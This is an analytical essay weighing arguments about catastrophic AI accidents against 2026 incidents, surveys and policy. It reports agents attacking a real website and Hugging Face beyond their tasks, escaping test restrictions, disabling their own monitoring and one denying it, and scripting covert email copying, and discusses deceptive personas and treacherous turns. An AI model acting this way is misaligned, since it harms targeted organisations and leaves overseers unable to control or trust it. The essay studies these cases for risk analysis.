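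Prompts can also produce this behaviour. On 20 October 2026, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the Capabilities Index. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that a company called Trajectory Labs had given them a deliberately impossible task, to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. Nobody told them to attack a website. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The sceptic is right that the instructions made trouble more likely, but managers often tell employees not to give up, and few employees respond by committing a crime.

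Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that one of the models published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so this case is weaker evidence of what the models were aiming at than the OpenAI case is. It is better evidence that ordinary human mistakes do more harm when the system is a capable attacker.

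The general accident argument requires only that nobody intended the harm, and an accident can still be somebody's fault. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims, but even if Bonta is right about the culture, nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

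### Is the harm growing?

The number of incidents is a poor guide to how dangerous each AI agent is. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. One allegation is that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents in September. Companies now run far more agents than they did a year earlier and look much harder for misbehaviour, so the count would have risen even if each agent had been no more dangerous.

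METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which avoids one common objection. It still includes 21 incidents from documents Anthropic published about three recent models, 13 of them involving Mythos Preview. But companies choose what to publish, and METR warns that much worse incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

A comparison of two models on the same test is better evidence. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated attacks it had run with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model. Two models are too few to establish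 a general pattern, and the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the newer model attempting such attacks more often and how much from its being better at completing them. That distinction hardly matters for the general accident argument, because a system that fails in the same way but more competently does more harm.

The damage has been small, and nobody is known to have died or lost a large sum of money in any of these cases. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported that investigators had traced the November failures at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. When the failures happened, the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible.

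### Did anyone correct the problem in time?

Warning signs came before the serious failure, as the case for gradual progress predicts, but they led to much less correction than it predicts. An OpenAI agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, and one first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw both kinds of activity in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff, who didn't know what the earlier signs meant, closed the gaps they had found and allowed the tests to resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in came on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access and eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI wasn't running the monitoring it already used elsewhere on these tests. It estimates that this monitoring, in its current form, would have alerted staff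 more than a day before the breach.

So the warnings came, as Garfinkel had predicted, but for almost two months nobody who could act on them understood them. Disclosure was also inconsistent. In September, the public learned from outside researchers that agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reports that the company published six more incidents under those rules less than two weeks later.

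The companies did more after the break-in. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run and extended its monitoring. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses count against the view that competition makes any pause impossible.

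The pauses were short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training again got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then halted training and tool use for its most capable models more generally, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments in internal tests.

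The shelved release is the best evidence that companies correct problems early. OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model, and gave up revenue by doing so. But this was one decision by one company, and it came after months of bad publicity. A company with a clean record and a rival just ahead of it might release the model anyway.

By October OpenAI was noticing problems much faster. On 3 October an agent turned off security alerts because it took a researcher's instruction not to send messages to cover them too. On 6 October another agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, although a different agent had warned it not to, and later denied removing it. OpenAI discovered each case on the day it happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Neither was serious enough under the company's rules to stop the work automatically.

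In both cases, the agents may have misinterpreted their instructions, as a sceptic would say. OpenAI suspects that they were too persistent and weren't trying to escape supervision, but ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company admits it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The cases are worrying either way, because early correction depends on monitoring, and agents working on a company's software may be able to change the monitoring too.

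In the latest case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, training meant to fix one problem caused another. Unlike the Comet investigators, who identified a cause, OpenAI has so far become better at catching these failures but still cannot say with confidence why they happen.

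### Hubinger's argument that this is the easy part

One reply to all this evidence is that it concerns the wrong failures. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned, and would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical human. He also expects developers to manage if they only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. But he worries that the problems that would make alignment hard have mostly not arisen yet.

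He divides the problem in two. The first part is supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. When a person can read a record of what a model did and see whether it was bad, developers can find a fault, fix it and check again. They can't do this once the work is too complicated for people to follow. The second part is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they will also behave well where nobody can check. Developers have already met this part, but only with models whose misalignment was easy to detect, because it appeared in their written reasoning and researchers could reproduce it in invented scenarios.

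At the beginning of 2024 Hubinger had put probabilities on three ways in which the second part could become catastrophic:

| Source of the misalignment | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training picks out a harmful "persona" from those the model has learned | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
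| Extensive training on long tasks in the real world selects for agents with long-term goals | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested |

If the three routes were independent, the midpoints of the 2024 figures would give a total of about 37%. Lowering the first to 3% and leaving the others unchanged would reduce the total only to 34%, so the good news so far has mostly concerned the route that worried him least.

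On the second route, Hubinger expects harmful personas to change as models improve. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so training favours personas that resemble fictional robots, which blackmail people and give themselves away. A stronger model could imitate a real superintelligence more successfully, and a misaligned persona of that kind would be much better at hiding what it is. The third route is closer to the classic argument. Hubinger thinks that enough training on long tasks that reward gathering resources may produce an agent with lasting goals. Such an agent would have a reason to fake good behaviour so that nobody changes its goals.

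It isn't quite fair to say that no evidence could count against Hubinger, even though visible failures are the easy version of the problem and an absence of failures might mean that the models are hiding them. He lowered his figure for the first route when the evidence went against it, and people can check the third route's prediction that misalignment will become harder to detect as companies train models on longer tasks.

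The events of 2026 fit Hubinger's description of the easy version fairly well. The Hugging Face agents wrote down what they were doing, and OpenAI's monitors could recognise it afterwards. But in one respect the hard version may be getting closer. Hubinger wrote that people needed AI to help them read records only because some were so long. Nine months later, Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to a model they didn't fully trust, and took a while to find some of its mistakes. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint against OpenAI also cites research the company published in November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

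### Which argument has the evidence favoured?

Failures of real AI systems support the general accident argument better than the other arguments compared here. Systems with quite different faults, from cheating on a test to misreading an instruction, did things that nobody wanted, and the more capable systems did them more effectively. No jump in capabilities preceded these failures, and explaining them has not required assuming that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

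The argument deserves only partial credit for this success, because it implies no particular probability and would also have fit a year with far fewer incidents. A specific argument that had predicted 2026 in detail would deserve more. Christiano's comes closest, since he expected systems to pursue what people measure at the expense of what people want, and the Hugging Face agents pursued a score to an absurd degree. But his scenarios describe an economy that depends on AI, which is very different from one failed test.

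The prediction that misaligned systems would show no signs of misalignment until they were strong has held up poorly, at least for the systems people have caught. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a narrower claim, that a system's good behaviour before it can take over is little evidence of how it will behave once it can. That claim has hardly been tested, because no system has yet been in a position to take over.

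Estimates of how far harm will grow also still rely on extrapolation. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is far more harm than the incidents so far, which involved limited private data and show only that harm is increasing. Arguing that it will grow that much requires evidence about how fast attackers and defenders are each improving. For the classic argument, the most telling discovery would be a model whose reasoning looked innocent and whose harmful aims showed up only in its internal workings.

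## Who accepts one claim and rejects the other?

The failures of 2026 have not brought people to agree about AI, partly because the transformation claim and the accident claim divide them differently. Some people accept both claims, a few doubt both, and a good many accept the first but not the second. (Few people defend the remaining combination, catastrophic accidents without a transformation, as a general view.)

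### AI as ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are probably the best-known people who accept the transformation claim and doubt the accident claim. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal while people stayed in charge of them. They expect AI's effects to take decades.

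Their reason is that a new method changes little by itself. Developers have to turn it into products, people have to decide to use them, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help to spot cases the doctor hasn't noticed.

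None of this requires AI to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that their view shouldn't gain sympathy from a disappointing new model or lose it from a breakthrough. The steep rise in test scores since then is therefore not much evidence against their view.

On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power. Many people who worry about misalignment assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and so concentrate on giving those systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible where possible, and install automatic cut-offs like those regulators introduced for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010.

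This is easier if AI systems don't greatly outperform people who have AI to help them, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their essay that they mostly won't. They also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) has since reported that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly. That objection seems fair, but their prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

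### Their case on accidents and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will usually have good reasons to prevent accidents, and regulators can step in where they don't. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and prepared to shut down, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, by contrast, competition kept rewarding risky designs because it was hard to show which harms the products had caused. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

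They also admit exceptions. A company might control so many devices that one mistake could cause widespread damage before the company went out of business. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not count against the risk of an accidental war.

They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. A system has to behave well in many minor jobs before anyone trusts it with an important one, so a system that takes commands too literally should never earn that trust. This is a good answer to the common reading of the paperclip story, but a weaker one to the treacherous turn, since a deceptive system would pass the early tests on purpose. The essay treats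 deception as an engineering problem, and points out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements could settle which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation won't tell us whether leaders will start one. Still, a 2% chance of an impact was a good reason to keep watching YR4, and the essay itself makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

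### Does slow adoption protect people?

According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, AI's benefits and risks come when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so slow adoption gives everyone time. The best reply to this view is that the attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test, so no customer had to adopt anything first.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about deliberate harm in a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They write that an attacker can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. The same is true of an agent that escapes from a test.

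They could answer that ordinary precautions, such as the monitoring that OpenAI wasn't using on those tests, would probably have worked. So the incident supports their view that the engineering isn't especially mysterious. But it counts against their view of incentives, since a leading company with a lot to lose still left the precaution out.

Their argument also covers a limited period. They don't claim that progress will stop once AI is far more advanced than today, and they decline to say what comes afterwards, comparing themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who could not have predicted electricity. The accident claim isn't limited to any period, so someone could agree with them about the next few decades and still think a catastrophe might happen later.

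Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, wrote a long reply to the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor feel it mostly talks past them. Alexander thinks a great deal depends on whether AI will improve itself, whereas they think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems and wouldn't be removed by a better design. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply that makes many of Alexander's points with newer evidence, suggests people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

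The journalist Derek Thompson accepts only half of Kapoor and Narayanan's view. He agrees that AI has affected jobs slowly, citing low unemployment and ordinary economic growth, but he expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many areas, including cyberattacks and biology. These positions are consistent, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept, because their economic argument is about how long organisations take to change, while their argument about misuse is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

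### Danger without rogue AI

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks both sides pay too much attention to whether AI will escape control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he says the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give whoever uses it. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

Nielsen illustrates this with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders wanted to bring about the end of the world, and according to one historian the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. A lack of competence limited the damage more than the cult's intentions did, and a system that works like a team of brilliant scientific advisers could supply that competence. Nielsen doubts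 that training such systems to refuse will help for long, because other developers will choose different limits and it is cheap to retrain a model whose parameters are public. He also thinks much alignment work makes matters worse, because it speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

Nielsen is right that refuting the treacherous turn leaves other routes to an existential catastrophe open. But in his main scenario, a cult misuses AI to release a virus on purpose, which doesn't support the claim about accidents. His mousepox example supports it better. In the 2000s, researchers accidentally created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. A laboratory with a far more capable AI assistant could accidentally do something similar with a human disease, even if the assistant did exactly what the researchers asked.

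He thinks the best objection is that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, as they did with the damage to the ozone layer. He answers that this works only if capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and he expects a "major discontinuity in individual capability" if people can get access to the systems. So his argument does need a kind of jump, a sudden increase in what one person can do rather than one system leaping ahead of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the person still needs materials and equipment, and that those are what should be controlled.

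### Doubts about the first claim

Prominent critics who reject the transformation claim outright are harder to find. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, comes fairly close to rejecting it for present methods. In September 2026, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Field (2025) names him in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* as someone who thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero.

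His objection applies only to language models, though. Another kind of system might reach human level even if they can't, and Nielsen says his argument doesn't depend on which method succeeds or whether it takes decades. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised companies' claims about language models, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Even if he is right, we learn little about either claim, since a technology can transform the world without being general, as steam engines did.

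At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that under present methods the second claim practically follows from the first, because anyone who builds a superintelligence will lose control of it.

### Two reasons to work on safety

People support safety work for different reasons. In his comment on Adamczewski's work, Rohin Shah wrote that the argument that "motivates me most" was that AI will have a very large impact and that it is worth trying to make that impact positive. He treated gradual misalignment as an especially important case, and admitted that he had little idea how likely the risks unrelated to alignment were. On its own, his argument doesn't show that people have leverage over AI's impact, a gap Garfinkel pointed out in 2018. Shah's own research fills part of that gap by addressing one particular problem.

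Garfinkel came to hold almost the opposite combination of views. He was running the Centre for the Governance of AI when he recorded Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, soon after Microsoft released its Bing chatbot. By then he thought several other harms were more likely than a catastrophe from unsafe AI. For instance, he gave more than a 10% chance that automation would be bad for democracy, because governments would no longer need people's labour or human police. Even so, he thought people who care about the long run should probably put unsafe AI first.

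The deciding factor for Garfinkel was how much people could do to change the outcome. Almost nobody wants an AI system that does things no one wants, so if researchers find reliable ways to tell safe systems from dangerous ones soon enough, developers will use them. Safe systems can then help defend against any others. If researchers find these methods too late, the damage might be permanent. More research and less haste could therefore affect which of these happens. Garfinkel couldn't make a similar argument about democracy, because competition between countries might undo any agreement.

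Garfinkel later put the risk from unsafe AI this century in the low to middle single digits, as a percentage. In 2020 he had given 0.1% to 1% for existential catastrophes from AI of every kind, so his estimate had risen several-fold, although he still thought the classic arguments had serious gaps. He expected that closer study would probably make people less worried, but saw perhaps a 10% chance that someone would fill the gaps and find the arguments very strong. If the risk were 30% in that case and 1% otherwise (both figures are invented), the total would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think further research may show there was little to fear. They call misalignment speculative for that reason, while Garfinkel concludes that it deserves priority for now.

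His remaining worry came partly from comparing AI training with evolution. Most people would refuse to kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for $10, even if nobody would find out, although evolution never selected specifically against it. He took this to suggest that penalising violence in training might produce a general aversion to it. But evolution also produced people with no such aversion, and people who care about digital minds in distant galaxies, which nobody would have predicted. He found it hard to be calm about giving important responsibilities to systems produced by a similarly opaque process.

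| Who | Will AI transform the world? | Could accidents be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Not through language models | Puts the existential risk at effectively zero |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, over decades | Mostly manageable, and catastrophic misalignment is speculative |
| Nielsen | Yes, if superintelligence arrives | Possibly, but the main danger is the power it gives people |
| Shah | Yes | Yes, though he expects people to cope |
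| Garfinkel | Very likely | Yes, with a low to middle single-digit percentage risk this century |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

### Three objections from the newspapers

Much public criticism of AI risk doesn't fit neatly into this table. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments found mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and blogs.

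They call the first the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to do the same. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence, has made a version of this argument.

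Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the talk caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Executives signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, but so did academics and many others with no company to promote.

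This argument is about how to divide attention, and someone who accepts both claims could agree with it. AI could transform the world and cause a catastrophe even if talking about it did distract people from other problems.

The second is the Argument from Human Frailty, which attributes the danger to people's failings rather than to AI. It counts against stories about machines that turn on their makers, but hardly weakens the accident claim, which covers negligence and bad judgement. The third, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that people will have opportunities to step in before things go too far. It directly opposes the accident claim and relies on the same hope as the case for gradual progress. The events at OpenAI suggest that such opportunities arise, but that people can miss several in a row. None of the three arguments gives a reason to doubt that AI will be transformative.

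### What surveys of the disagreement have found

For his survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. The respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew various terms from machine learning and AI safety.

Field found two outlooks. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate the risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. These outlooks are tendencies more than separate camps, because Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation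 in the other.

The answers were less divided than the labels suggest. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. That position is reasonable and close to Garfinkel's.

Many didn't know the vocabulary. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, as had 70% of academics. (The paper's summary gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, but this seems to be the share who knew it at least fairly well.) The least concerned were also the least familiar with such terms, and Field suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help.

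Learning the term "instrumental convergence" might make people worry, but the survey can't show that it does. People who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship. When asked why people in his field had such high risk estimates, Garfinkel thought the arguments, self-selection and the influence of colleagues could all be partly responsible, but he didn't know how much each contributed. In any case, the general accident argument doesn't use instrumental convergence, so someone could assess it well without having heard the term.

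The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) tested whether discussion would narrow people's disagreement. It recruited 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. After weeks of reading and argument, neither group had moved much towards the other.

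Yet they hardly disagreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Most of these sceptics therefore accepted something close to the transformation claim but doubted the danger. The two groups also disagreed much less about the danger over a longer period. For extinction or some other severe harm to humanity from AI within a thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

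The institute has since checked forecasts from an earlier tournament, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so, which is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress. The result is much weaker evidence about accidents, because a forecaster can underestimate how quickly AI learns mathematics and still be right that people will keep it under control.

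The participants in the 2024 project also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.

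## Which decisions need a specific argument, and which do not?

People who put the risk at 0.12% and people who put it at 20% may never agree on a number, but they don't always need to, because some decisions make sense on very weak assumptions. Other decisions make sense only if a particular account of the danger is right.

| Decision | What has to be true | What people lose if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
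| Fund research into whether there is a serious risk | A catastrophic accident is possible, and researchers can learn something about it in time | The money, and whatever else the researchers would have done |
| Require incident reports and outside audits | AI systems fail in unintended ways, and outsiders can learn about worse failures from the ones they see | Staff time and fees, and some caution if clean reports reassure people wrongly |
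| Choose one kind of alignment research over another | A particular account of how misalignment arises and why developers miss it | Years of work on the wrong problem |
| Halt development worldwide | Whoever builds superintelligence will probably lose control, slowing down wouldn't help enough, and the halt would last | AI's benefits for as long as the halt lasts, and possibly peace |

### Finding out whether there is a risk

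In the 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel said that people should take any claim of existential risk extremely seriously, even if they doubt the argument for it. For AI, he thought this meant putting a lot of resources into finding out whether there is a risk and what it looks like. But he didn't think people should treat the question as settled. He said nobody would be satisfied with the case for worrying about climate change if it rested on a few blog posts and one book that many people had moved away from.

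To see what such research could be worth, suppose a $10 billion precaution would prevent a $1 trillion disaster. The precaution is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. The chance is either 5% or 0.1%, and both seem equally likely. Buying the precaution now has an expected gain of $15.5 billion, because the average chance is 2.55%. If researchers could first find out which figure is right, people would buy the precaution only if the chance was 5%. Its gain would then be $40 billion, so the expected gain before the research is $20 billion. The research is therefore worth up to $4.5 billion, even though half the time it would find that the risk is low. It is worth nothing if the answer comes too late, or if nobody would act differently because of it.

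Choosing a career requires a more specific argument. Garfinkel supported the growth of the field, and thought alignment research was probably a very good choice for a machine-learning researcher who cares about the long run. But he was uncomfortable urging people to switch if they were leaning towards work on pandemics, better institutions or the worst outcomes of climate change. He argued that people get much more done in an area that fascinates them or where they already have skills and contacts. If a biologist would be three times as productive working on pandemics as on AI, switching to AI does more good only if the same amount of work is more than three times as valuable there. The general argument about accidents can't establish a ratio like that.

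In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel made a similar point about the effective altruist movement as a whole, arguing that its bet on AI should depend on how strong the arguments are. He thought examining those arguments might be especially valuable, since the result could shape the movement's spending for years. He told Lempel and colleagues that the examination needn't be a huge job, and that someone with five free hours a week could improve on what existed. Critics and defenders have since done much of that work, so one of his reasons for hesitating is now weaker, though the field is also much less neglected.

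### Reports and audits

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, depends on fairly few assumptions about AI risk. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the larger companies must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Amodei, whose company supported the law, hoped that such rules would show over time how likely and severe the risks are.

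Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Help with weapons is mostly a misuse risk. A model could attack a network or evade control for many reasons, including a misread instruction, so the general accident argument is enough to justify asking about those risks. The definition does not depend on a discontinuity or a universal drive for power.

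The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it does depend on the assumption that the danger comes from large models. It also depends on failures coming to light before a catastrophe. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve deaths, injuries or a disaster that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This exception comes closest to covering a treacherous turn, but a developer can report only the deceptions it catches. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would presumably have to qualify under this exception, and whether it does is open to dispute.

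Incident reports could miss some dangers. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses a distinction between decisive risks, where somebody or something abruptly causes a disaster, and accumulative ones, where connected systems become more fragile until a shock brings them down. Her example is the financial system, where banks reduced their cash reserves for decades. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so no failures prompted stricter rules until it was too late. Central banks now run stress tests to see how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Someone who worries about gradual disempowerment might want something similar, such as a test of whether a hospital or tax office could still function without its AI systems.

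Sceptics support many of these measures too. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as points of agreement with people who consider AI an abnormal technology. They note that the US federal government had not yet taken concrete action on any of them.

Reports and audits can still be a waste of time. Amodei warns of "safety theater" and has seen something like it in Anthropic's voluntary policy, where requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks aren't listed.

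### Choosing between kinds of alignment research

The general accident argument is much less help to someone deciding which research to fund, because it doesn't identify what will go wrong.

If the main danger is that training picks out a bad persona, it makes sense to work on a model's character. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that explains values and principles instead of only listing forbidden acts. Amodei thinks this carries over well to new situations but admits nobody can be sure. If the danger is a model that hides its aims, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and research into a model's internal workings matters more. Amodei compares this research to opening a watch that is still keeping time and finding a part that will soon break.

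Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the hard part is supervising systems smarter than their supervisors would put more effort into ways of checking work that people can't follow. Someone who expects AI systems to be maximisers would want a theory of how to build one that accepts correction. Monitoring and limits on access depend least on why a system misbehaves, though a sufficiently capable system might get round them.

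Researchers can lose a lot of work by relying on the wrong account of AI risk. Anyone guided by the common reading of the paperclip story might have spent years trying to write down human values exactly, only for language models to learn from examples how to interpret loosely worded requests. This is why Amodei wants researchers to pursue several independent methods. But a funder who rejects every specific argument has no good way to decide how much each method should get.

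### When should rules go further?

In January 2026 Amodei thought there was a decent chance that governments would eventually need to regulate AI much more strongly, but that doing so would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than existed then, and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work. He argued that laws impose costs on companies that doubt the risk, and that there is some chance those companies are right.

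By June, Amodei thought it was time to go beyond transparency. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models, as aviation regulators test aircraft, and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. His evidence was strongest for cyberattacks, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do. He wrote only that serious risks from models acting on their own "may not be far behind". The demonstrated danger of cyberattacks therefore helped to justify rules for the other three areas.

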